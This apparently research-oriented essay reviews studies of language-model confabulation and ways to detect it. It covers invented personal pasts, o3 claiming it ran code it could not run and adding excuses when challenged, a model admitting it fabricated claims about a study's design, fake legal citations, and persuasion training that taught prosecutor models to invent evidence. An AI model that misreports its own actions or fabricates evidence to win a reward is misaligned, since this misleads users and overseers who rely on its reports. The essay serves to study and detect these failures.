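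A language model has no childhood, pets or former jobs, so any claim to have had them is ungrounded. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) measured how often a model makes such claims. In a first attempt, the user put growing emotional pressure on the model to let them rely on it, and it invented almost nothing about itself. Chen then switched to messages in which a user described a personal experience and asked the model to respond in kind. With these messages, a reasoning model invented a past for itself on 39% of turns counting its written reasoning, and 36% counting the replies a user would see. It described pets, a working-class childhood with a particular mother, and a recent breakup.

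Under a plain assistant prompt, the rate was 22%. Chen concludes that the habit comes from the model and not just from the role it was given, but the difference suggests that the original prompt contributed substantially. Telling the model that it had no past cut the rate from 39% to 1%, while an unrelated instruction did not remove the habit. Because the rate depends so much on the prompt and the user's message, the 40% figure shouldn't be applied to other products.

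The amount of detail is not needed to identify this kind of claim as false. "I had a dog" is as certainly false as "I had a greyhound called Biscuit", so a detector would only have to recognise that the model is claiming a human past. It is harder to tell whether the invented past is evidence about the reliability of the rest of the reply. A model that claims to have grown up around elderly people may still give sound advice about caring for a parent, and Chen did not score the advice. Chen tested whether the invented stories made users more likely to depend on the model, but 19 pairs of dialogues were too few to tell. Chen calls the behaviour deception whatever its effects, but in the terms used here it is confabulation unless someone shows that the model intended to deceive.

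Models also claim to have done things they could not have done. Transluce, an AI research organisation, described many examples in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). The version of OpenAI's o3 that Transluce tested had no tool for running code, but the model often claimed to have run code. In one conversation, it said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer.

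When a user challenged its story, o3 could add more invented details. Asked for a large prime number, o3 gave one and said it had tested the number with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. When the user asked for the correct number, o3 said it was lost because the program had closed. Each new detail let o3 keep claiming that it had used a program, much as confabulating patients invent explanations when an interviewer points out a contradiction.

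Transluce suggested one reason for this that does not apply to patients. OpenAI's software removed o3's earlier reasoning from the conversation before each new turn, so when a user asked how it had found the number, o3 no longer had that reasoning and could only guess or admit that it didn't know.

Detail added under questioning may therefore be a stronger warning sign than detail in a first answer, but o3's case, like Henry's interview about his marriage, has no truthful speaker to compare it with. Transluce knew the claims were false because it knew which tools o3 had. An answer may also still be right when the model's account of its method is false. For example, a model could work out a sum correctly without any tool and then claim to have used one.

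### Accurate tables beside invented claims

The next case involves a much newer model, which made false claims it could have checked. In September 2026, a researcher was using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to help prepare a paper about how well AI agents find facts in large sets of documents. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the model presented accurate tables drawn from the experiment's result files and, in the same session, made three unsupported claims about how the study was built.

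The model wrongly described one script as the program that generated the hardest questions. It wrote that the paper had no test involving long chains of look-ups, although some questions were designed to need five. It also produced a ranked list of objections that a hostile reviewer might raise, based on an arrangement of the tested models that it had never checked. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies, challenged the model and consulted the source documents. The model then wrote that the tables were real but that it had fabricated other details.

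A detector that counted numbers would have done badly here, because the tables were full of precise figures grounded in files the model had read, while the invented claims were mostly general descriptions. A reader might have trusted those descriptions because of the accurate figures nearby, but correct tables were poor evidence that the description of the script was also correct.

Sánchez presents this as a single observation. It shows that a recent model can make grounded and ungrounded claims side by side, but not how often Fable 5 does this or whether other models do it more. The evidence that the two kinds of claim did not differ in tone is weaker. Sánchez judged the tone after learning which claims were false, and unlike in the choice blindness experiments, no blinded raters compared the passages.

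After Sánchez confronted it, the model wrote that it had invented the statements "to sound complete". This is a claim about its own motives, and it may be no better grounded than the description of the script.

The paper's main experiment gives some support to the observation about tone. Six models from different companies answered 41 questions, three times each, by searching a folder of mostly irrelevant documents. Of the 167 wrong answers that had a numerical confidence rating, 72% were rated 80 or more out of 100. That share fell to about half under a provisional rescoring that accepted more variation in wording, so the exact figure is uncertain, but many confident errors remained. The answer format also required every answer to list evidence files, so the mere presence of sources can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

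### Reports that may be right at their core

A model's account of its own workings isn't always invented. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested such accounts at Anthropic by controlling what there was to report. He obtained a pattern representing a concept by recording a model's activations on text about it and subtracting its activations on other text. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

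With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Anthropic's publicly released Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. In one successful trial, Lindsey injected a pattern derived from text in capital letters. The model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting before the injection could have changed its output in a way that gave it a clue.

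The model also described the thought as "overly intense" and said that it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey could verify the detection and the concept, but not these descriptions, which he thinks may be embellishments prompted by the wording of the question. In other trials the model claimed to have emotional reactions. According to a 2026 version of the paper, models often add such details. Lindsey's experiment shows that a model can surround a grounded claim with details that nobody can check, but not that those details are false.

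Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They could check the concept each model named against the one injected, and the models often reported an injection correctly but named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. A model could thus be right that there was an injection and still make up the most specific part of its report, the name of the concept.

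The wrong guesses tended to be more concrete than the concepts researchers had injected. Even with the apples excluded, the effect size for Qwen was 0.30, and the difference for Llama was similar. This is one of the few direct hints that invented content is more vivid than the truth it replaces. It is consistent with Garrow's lantern, a common object that a model might produce by default when it has no better answer. But the effect is small, and it concerns single words produced while researchers were interfering with the models' activations.

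The detections are also in some doubt. Under injection at one setting, Qwen reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It also said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It correctly reported injections more often than it gave either of these answers, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the result at these settings. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found no false positives across a variety of prompts, which supports the view that models can detect an injection.

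Lindsey also ran an experiment that closely resembles the swapped photographs in the choice blindness studies. He asked a model for the first word that a sentence brought to mind, but filled in an unrelated answer, such as "bread", on its behalf. The model usually called the answer an accident when asked whether it had meant to say it. But when he injected the concept of bread into the model's activations at a point before the answer, the model tended to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for having thought of it. It stated the reason confidently in one example, and in another it gave a bizarre reason and then backed away from it.

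These experiments show that embellished reports can be true. A user who dismissed every report with colourful description would also dismiss the correct detections. We can't yet say whether such description helps distinguish false reports from true ones, because the public versions of Claude made no false reports to compare. Lindsey also tested internal versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, and some of these often reported thoughts when he had injected none. Researchers could compare the number of descriptive details in these models' false and true reports.

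### Invented citations

A court citation, unlike an inner experience, names a record that anyone can look up. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since built a public database of court decisions about such material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

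The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the whole quarter. Later additions may raise the recent figures, since courts take time to rule and Charlotin has to find the rulings. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't many cases, "all things considered".

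A search of court records can expose a fabricated case within minutes, which is unusual for an invented detail. Hicks warns that the search shows only whether the case exists. A lawyer still has to read a real case to learn whether it supports the point, and check that no later court has overturned it. The core claim in a brief is usually the statement of law, which can be correct even if the model invented the case cited for it. Charlotin's totals don't show how often that happens.

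Removing the invented detail can make a false claim harder to spot. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed fabricated quotation marks from a brief but left in the false statements of law. A detector that looked for suspicious quotations would have flagged the original brief but not the revised one.

News articles can contain the same mixture. A June 2026 Techdirt post listed five experts whom one news site had quoted within two months as supposed staff members of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. None of them exists. The site linked one of the names to a story about an Alabama family whose son was missing in Japan. A phone call to the foundation would show that the expert was invented, but not whether the son was missing. The post doesn't prove that a language model wrote the articles.

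Invented references turn up in academic writing too. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. Of these, 55% of the GPT-3.5 references and 18% of the GPT-4 references did not exist. Both models are now obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Because the researchers checked every reference, including those that looked sound, they could calculate a rate, which can't be done from a collection of discovered fakes.

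### Which cases get noticed

Charlotin states that the *AI Hallucination Cases* database does not cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings. It includes an invented citation only if the citation reached a court, somebody noticed it, and the court addressed it in a decision. It therefore omits fake cases that lawyers catch before filing and briefs in which a model cited every case correctly.

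Experiments can avoid this by counting every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. We can't compare these percentages with Charlotin's count, because nobody knows how many filings contain text from a model.

Missing totals matter more because people probably notice some ungrounded claims more often than others. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 2,000 are ungrounded, and that half of the ungrounded answers and half of the grounded ones are detailed, so detail has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose also that users report 5% of the detailed ungrounded answers, because a nonexistent witness or a MacBook makes a good story, but only 1% of the plain ungrounded ones.

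Of the 60 reported failures, 50 (83%) will be detailed and 10 will be plain. Comparing this with the 50% of grounded answers that are detailed would give a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 and an AUC of 0.67, but both figures would come entirely from the way people report failures. The distortion might cancel out if users reported grounded answers in the same way, but few people report correct answers.

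Selection can also work in the other direction. Collections of cases will contain too few inventions that nobody can check, such as Garrow's lantern, except where the claim is impossible for a model, as with o3's laptop or a childhood. Collecting more cases of the same sort can't correct for this, because readers had no way to recognise the missing ones.

The researchers' choices also make these failures look more common, and often more colourful, than they would in a random sample. Chen set aside conversations that produced almost no invented past and moved to material that encouraged it. Transluce looked for false claims about running code, and Lindsey says he deliberately chose the settings for his most striking examples. These are sensible ways to study how a failure happens.

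Some of these cases could still be used to compare grounded and ungrounded claims properly. An independent checker could draw claims at random from the 7,149-line log of Sánchez's session with Fable 5 and decide which had support in the files the model had read. Someone else, without knowing the verdicts, could count the details around each claim. The results would cover only one session, but they would include the grounded claims that nobody had a reason to write about.

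## Building and testing a detector

A detector has to score every answer, including the grounded ones, which people rarely write about. It can use supporting detail in at least four ways.

| Design | What it needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the detail | The finished text | Almost none | The count also depends on the topic, the request and the model |
| Score each detail with a probe | Activations from a model that writes or reads the text | Low per answer, but training labels are expensive | It may have nothing to score in the core claim |
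| Ask for more detail in fresh sessions and compare | Access to the model | Several extra answers per claim | It misses errors that the model repeats |
| Ask for a source and check it | A database and the text of the source | Seconds to find a record, longer to read it | Many obscure claims have no accessible source |

### Counting the detail

A program would separate the core claim from the rest of the answer, count the names, dates, numbers, quotations and sources in the rest, and flag answers that have unusually many for their length and topic. In the bridge answer, an ordinary program for tagging names and numbers would find "1931" and "Thomas Garrow" but miss the carts and the lantern. A person or a language model would have to count those, so a detector that uses only the tagging program would miss most unverifiable detail.

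A count of details should at least do better than answer length, which is easier to measure. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of several sampled answers predicted errors with average AUCs of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, slightly better than the length of a single answer. Length may explain much of the success of some elaborate detectors. EigenScore, for example, measures how much a model's activations vary between repeated answers, and its scores correlated with length at 0.83 and 0.89.

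A length cutoff that suits one model may not suit another. In *HalluCXR*, the test of models that interpret chest X-rays, 59% of the shortest fifth of answers contained hallucinations, compared with 35% of the next fifth and 97% of the longest. The rate for the shortest answers was high because one model gave short answers that were often wrong. A cutoff that flagged only long answers would miss them. Length could predict hallucinations much better within a single model, with AUCs of about 0.9 for three of the models.

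In citations, less detail can be a sign of hallucination. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four academic fields and checked 69,557 citations against three databases. Only 5% of the citations classed as hallucinated included "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.23. The hallucinated citations also listed slightly fewer authors on average (1.81 against 2.07).

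Naser then trained a classifier on 27 features of the citation's text, such as the number of authors, the year and the length of the title. It had an AUC of 0.876. When Naser trained it on citations from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth, the average AUC fell to 0.834, and the results ranged from 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5.

The labels make these figures hard to interpret. About 58% of the citations that Naser classed as hallucinated were near matches to a real work. When another model searched the web for 75 near matches, it classified 71 as genuine. If we count near matches as real, the share of hallucinated citations falls from 42% to 17%. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to recognise real references that a model had copied badly. Author names also accounted for 20 of the 100 points in the matching score, so a real citation without recognisable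 authors was more likely to be labelled hallucinated.

### Scoring each detail with a probe

Obeso and colleagues' probes score each name or date as the model writes it. The simplest version adds almost no computation, because it reads activations that the model produces anyway. Labeling the training data takes the most work, because a second model has to search the web for every detail.

Developers can reuse some of those labels. A probe on one Mistral model did about as well when trained on labelled answers from a small Llama model as when trained on Mistral's own. Probes on that Mistral model and two others reached AUCs between 0.87 and 0.90 with only 2,000 labelled answers each. The best probe on Llama-3.3-70B caught 72% of hallucinated details in long factual answers at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 71% in medical answers, which were not in its training data.

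These rates apply to single details, and a false-alarm rate of 10% per detail can produce a much higher rate per answer. Suppose a program flags an answer whenever the probe flags any detail in it, and false alarms are independent. An answer with three grounded details then has a 27% chance of being falsely flagged, and one with 20 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20), so the program would largely be detecting long answers. To keep the false-alarm rate at 10% for answers with 20 details, the rate per detail would have to be about 0.5%.

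Scoring only the core claim would avoid this problem, but we can't tell from the published 72% how well the probe would do on a claim without a name or date, such as the one about the floods. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production use.

### How many flags would be right

By Bayes' rule, the value of a flag depends on the base rate as well as on the detector's error rates:

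share of flags that are right = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r is the share of ungrounded claims that the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate.

A cue with an AUC of 0.65, about the same as narrativity in FaithDial, would flag about 23% of ungrounded claims at a cutoff that flags 10% of grounded ones, if both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread. Under that assumption, the average score of ungrounded claims is 0.545 standard deviations above that of grounded claims. The cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the grounded average, which is 0.74 above the ungrounded average.

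The table compares this cue with a probe that catches 72% of ungrounded claims at the same false-alarm rate. The probe's figure is for details, so using it for core claims, as the table does, probably overstates the probe's performance.

| Per 1,000 claims | Ungrounded claims caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, 10% ungrounded | 23 | 90 | 20% |
| Probe, 10% ungrounded | 72 | 90 | 44% |
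| Cue, 5% ungrounded | 12 | 95 | 11% |
| Probe, 5% ungrounded | 36 | 95 | 27% |

When 10% of claims are ungrounded, the cue gives four false alarms for every correct flag. The absence of a flag is also little evidence that a claim is grounded, because 8.7% of unflagged claims are still ungrounded. The probe reduces that share to 3.3%.

A stricter cutoff would help the probe much more than the cue. At this base rate, half the flags are right when a flag's likelihood ratio is 9. The probe's ratio is already 7.2, but the cue's reaches 9 only at a cutoff so high that it would catch about one ungrounded claim in 5,000, assuming the scores still follow the bell curves that far out.

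Flags are more useful where ungrounded claims are common. If 40% of claims were ungrounded, about 61% of the cue's flags and 83% of the probe's would be right. Even a weak cue might then be good enough for choosing which claims a person should check first.

### Asking for more detail and comparing the answers

A reader can't check Garrow's lantern against any record, but can ask the model about it again in separate sessions. The answers should agree if the model has information about the watchman, but may differ if it is guessing. Agreement can therefore provide evidence even about unverifiable details.

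Manakul and colleagues published SelfCheckGPT, an early method of this kind, in 2023. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) credits them with pioneering the approach of asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree.

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked models for details that were not in their original answers. They compared this to how detectives interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. Each model first produced 1,000 titles of supposed computer science references. For each title, the researchers asked the same model in three fresh sessions who the authors were, then had it estimate how much the lists of names overlapped. They treated a title as hallucinated if a web search for its exact wording found nothing.

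For GPT-4, this method had an AUC of 0.878. Asking directly, ten times per title, whether the reference existed did about as well, at 0.887. Asking for authors worked better than the direct questions for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the two methods worked best for every model. Running all the methods on GPT-4's titles cost about $74, or seven cents per title at 2023 prices. The researchers called their approach "impractically expensive".

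The method failed when the wrong answer was easy to guess. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, which resembles a real textbook's, and named that textbook's authors in all three sessions. The method also raised false alarms when a model had learned a real title but not its authors. The same could happen with the bridge if the model had read only one line saying that floods closed it. Its core claim would be grounded, but its answers about who ordered the closure would vary.

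Agrawal and colleagues suggest extending the method by asking for "notable, distinguishing details" of whatever the model has described. We might ask which official closed the bridge, what the inspection found and how long the repairs took. The questions should not mention Garrow, because the model could then build its answers around him. They should also be about the closure, since agreement about the watchman's name would be weak evidence about the floods.

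Naser's study includes a simpler and more recent check, which tests only whether a citation recurs. Citations that a model gave in just one of three runs matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two runs. Similarly, titles that only one model cited were real 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more models cited. (Naser also gives 91.8%, apparently for exactly three.) Famous works are more likely both to recur and to be real, so familiarity explains some of this gap. Used as a filter, the check would also discard many real but little-known papers.

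Errors that a model repeats across samples are a more basic problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected a model's most likely answer to each question and 15 randomly sampled answers. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. Semantic entropy had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones, as expected from a method that measures variation in meaning.

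The share of self-consistent errors therefore largely determines how well a consistency check works. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to science questions, the AUC was 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. If a quarter of the errors were self-consistent, the combined AUC would be about 0.78, and if half were, it would be 0.67. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so consistency checks may become less useful as models improve.

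*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports tests of several detectors on 16 models. The detectors' scores depended more on whether a model's answer stayed the same when the prompt changed than on whether the answer was correct.

A second model can help, because different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues combined a probe on the model that wrote the answer with a probe on another model that read it. This raised the AUCs for self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. These results come from trivia and science questions, though. Two models with no information about the bridge could both answer "floods" every time, because it is the obvious guess.

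### Asking for a source and checking it

Another option is to ask the model for the source of its core claim. A program then looks up the source and checks whether its text supports the claim.

*Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether citations are real. A language model splits each citation into its title, authors, journal and year. The tool then searches the academic database Semantic Scholar for similar papers and scores the best match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 25 for the authors and 15 for the journal. A citation counts as verified if it scores 80 or more, partial if it scores 60 to 79, and probably hallucinated if it scores below 60.

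With these weights, a citation with a real title but entirely wrong authors and the wrong journal would score 60, a partial match. One with the right title and authors but the wrong journal would score 85 and pass. The tool's test set was 100 confirmed hallucinated citations from papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Because the set contained only fakes, it can be used to measure how many fakes the tool misses, but not how often it rejects real citations.

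Looking up a citation is quick. Naser's searches of three databases took a median of 1.2 seconds per citation. Checking everything in a long answer takes much more work because, as Obeso and colleagues note, one sentence can contain tens of claims that each need several searches. Checking only the core claim would avoid most of those searches.

Databases are also incomplete. Naser had a model search the web for 75 citations that had no close match, and it found that 8 were real. The only record of an obscure bridge might be a paper report in a county archive. A detector that flagged every claim without an online source would flag most local history, whether grounded or not.

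An invented source is also weaker evidence against the core claim than it seems. A model may learn that floods closed the bridge without learning where that was published, then make up a newspaper article when asked for a source. Naser's models gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for any, so asking for citations seems to prompt models to invent them. To interpret a fake source, we would need to know how often models invent sources for grounded claims. Naser did not measure this, because the citations were not attached to claims.

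Asking for checkable detail helps to catch human liars because they tend to avoid giving it. Checking a claim against real sources doesn't depend on that tendency, because a source that supports the claim is direct evidence for it, however much detail surrounds it.

### What training does to the cue

If developers penalized a model during training for the number of details it gave, the model could reduce the penalty by leaving out Garrow and the year 1931 while still claiming that floods closed the bridge. The answer would contain fewer false statements, but the core claim would be no better grounded, and the detector would no longer flag it.

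Training can also increase the amount of invented detail. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade a juror, played by another model, and was rewarded mainly for increasing the juror's stated probability of conviction.

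When the juror's belief began at 10%, the prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The average increase in the juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Both models also invented more when tested on selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

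The prosecutor argued for conviction in every game, so its core claim was the same before and after training, while the number of invented details rose sixfold. A detector with a fixed cutoff would have treated the later arguments as much more suspicious, although the defendants were just as likely to be guilty as before. By the end of training, nearly every game against this juror contained an invented detail, so the presence of one could no longer distinguish strong cases from weak ones.

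Wei and colleagues also analysed 8,800 games to see which tactics were associated with larger changes in belief, after adjusting for the case, the model and the prompt. Inventing evidence had one of the strongest associations, as did some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument. These correlations don't establish that the inventions persuaded the juror. One model both played the juror and identified the inventions, so anything it tends to miss could affect both measurements.

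The researchers collected claims that the prosecutor models had invented at different stages of training, then asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. On any fixed set of claims, models from later in training made more mistakes. But the claims invented later in training were easier to spot, perhaps because they were more blatant. The models also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of their argument to the juror than when asked separately. This suggests that a detector that asks a model to check its own claims should do so in a fresh session and be tested again after any further training.

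The researchers then tried three kinds of remedy. Telling the models which tactics were acceptable, and training them on clean examples beforehand, reduced misaligned tactics at first, but the benefit shrank as the persuasion training went on. Penalising misaligned tactics cut their number by more than half, mostly by reducing coercive ones, such as pressing the juror to change their mind. Tactics that distort the facts, including invention, were harder to remove. Training the models to recognise inventions made them almost perfectly accurate at it, but they used about as many misaligned tactics as before, so a model that can detect its own inventions may still make them.

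Other training may weaken consistency checks. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models on factual questions, rewarding correct final answers. The models often made false statements in their reasoning before reaching the right answer, and the reward reinforced the whole text. Atmakuru and Goyal then turned these false statements into multiple-choice questions. The models chose the false statements 4.83 percentage points more often after the training step that rewarded them, compared with an increase of 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. The models memorized the statements they had retracted about as well as the rest.

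If a model invented the name Thomas Garrow during training and was rewarded for it, it might later give that name in every session. A consistency check would then classify the name as knowledge, although no evidence supported it. This is my inference. The study did not test consistency checks, and its multiple-choice results may not carry over to free writing. The models also became less likely to abstain on the statements they had been rewarded for, which would make such errors harder to notice.

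### A fair test of detail as a cue

To test whether detail makes a core claim less likely to be true, researchers should compare answers to the same prompt. They could choose several hundred obscure subjects with a reliable record of the core fact, such as bridges whose closure reports survive, and ask a model about each one 20 times. For each question, they would pair every wrong answer with every right one and calculate how often the wrong answer has more detail, counting ties as half. Averaging the results across questions gives an AUC that differences between topics can't affect. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong would drop out.

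Some right answers would be lucky guesses. To account for this, researchers could invent a set of bridges, train an open-weight model on short reports about why a random half of them closed, and then ask it about all of them. The random split should make the two halves otherwise alike, and the researchers would know which core claims could be grounded. Some reports should give only the reason for the closure, and others should add several details, since a model may copy the level of detail it has read.

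The person who labels the core claim shouldn't see the supporting detail. One person could rewrite each answer as a single plain statement, such as "Floods closed the bridge", and another could check it against the record. A third could count the details without seeing the core claim.

Without this separation, a test could find a link that the labelling itself created. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automated labels with human ones for 900 answers from three models. One prompt led judges to flag as a hallucination anything that a short reference answer didn't support. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 76% of the answers that the human annotator had accepted, compared with about 15% when the prompt asked about factual correctness. In a separate check with the stricter prompt, removing the extra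 material from answers cut false alarms from 52.9% to 23.2%.

Even the human labels in that study wouldn't be suitable here. Under them, an answer with a correct core claim counts as hallucinated if one added detail is false. By the conjunction rule, answers with more details will tend to be labelled hallucinated more often, even if their core claims are just as accurate.

Refusals and requests for clarification need their own category. In *Wrong with Confidence*, both raters marked all 19 such replies in a shared sample as incorrect, although the study's rules counted them as abstentions. An audit later moved 247 replies into the right category. The study also registered its hypotheses before scoring began, which would be valuable here because details can be counted in many ways.

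The test should control for length, since longer answers have room for more detail. Researchers could compare answers of similar length, or measure how much a detail count improves on a prediction from length alone. But adding detail also makes an answer longer, so either control could remove part of the effect of detail. It would be best to report results both with and without the control. The prompt should not ask for a fixed length, because that might lead the model to pad its answers.

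A detector should count verifiable and unverifiable details separately, using rules written in advance. A combined count could hide opposite effects, for example if ungrounded answers contained fewer dates but more anecdotes.

Finally, researchers should set the cutoff using some models and then test it, unchanged, on models from other developers. Naser's results for Kimi K2.5 suggest how much worse a detector can perform on an unfamiliar model. The test models should also include newer versions of those used to set the cutoff, because a deployed detector would have to work after each update. Along with the AUC, researchers should report how many ungrounded claims the cutoff catches and how many false alarms it raises.

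A small study could easily miss a weak cue. To have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC of 0.55, a simple comparison needs about 520 grounded and 520 ungrounded answers, while an AUC of 0.60 needs about 130 of each. These figures assume independent answers, but repeated answers to the same question resemble one another, so a real study would probably need more. It would also need enough answers for each kind of detail and each held-out model.
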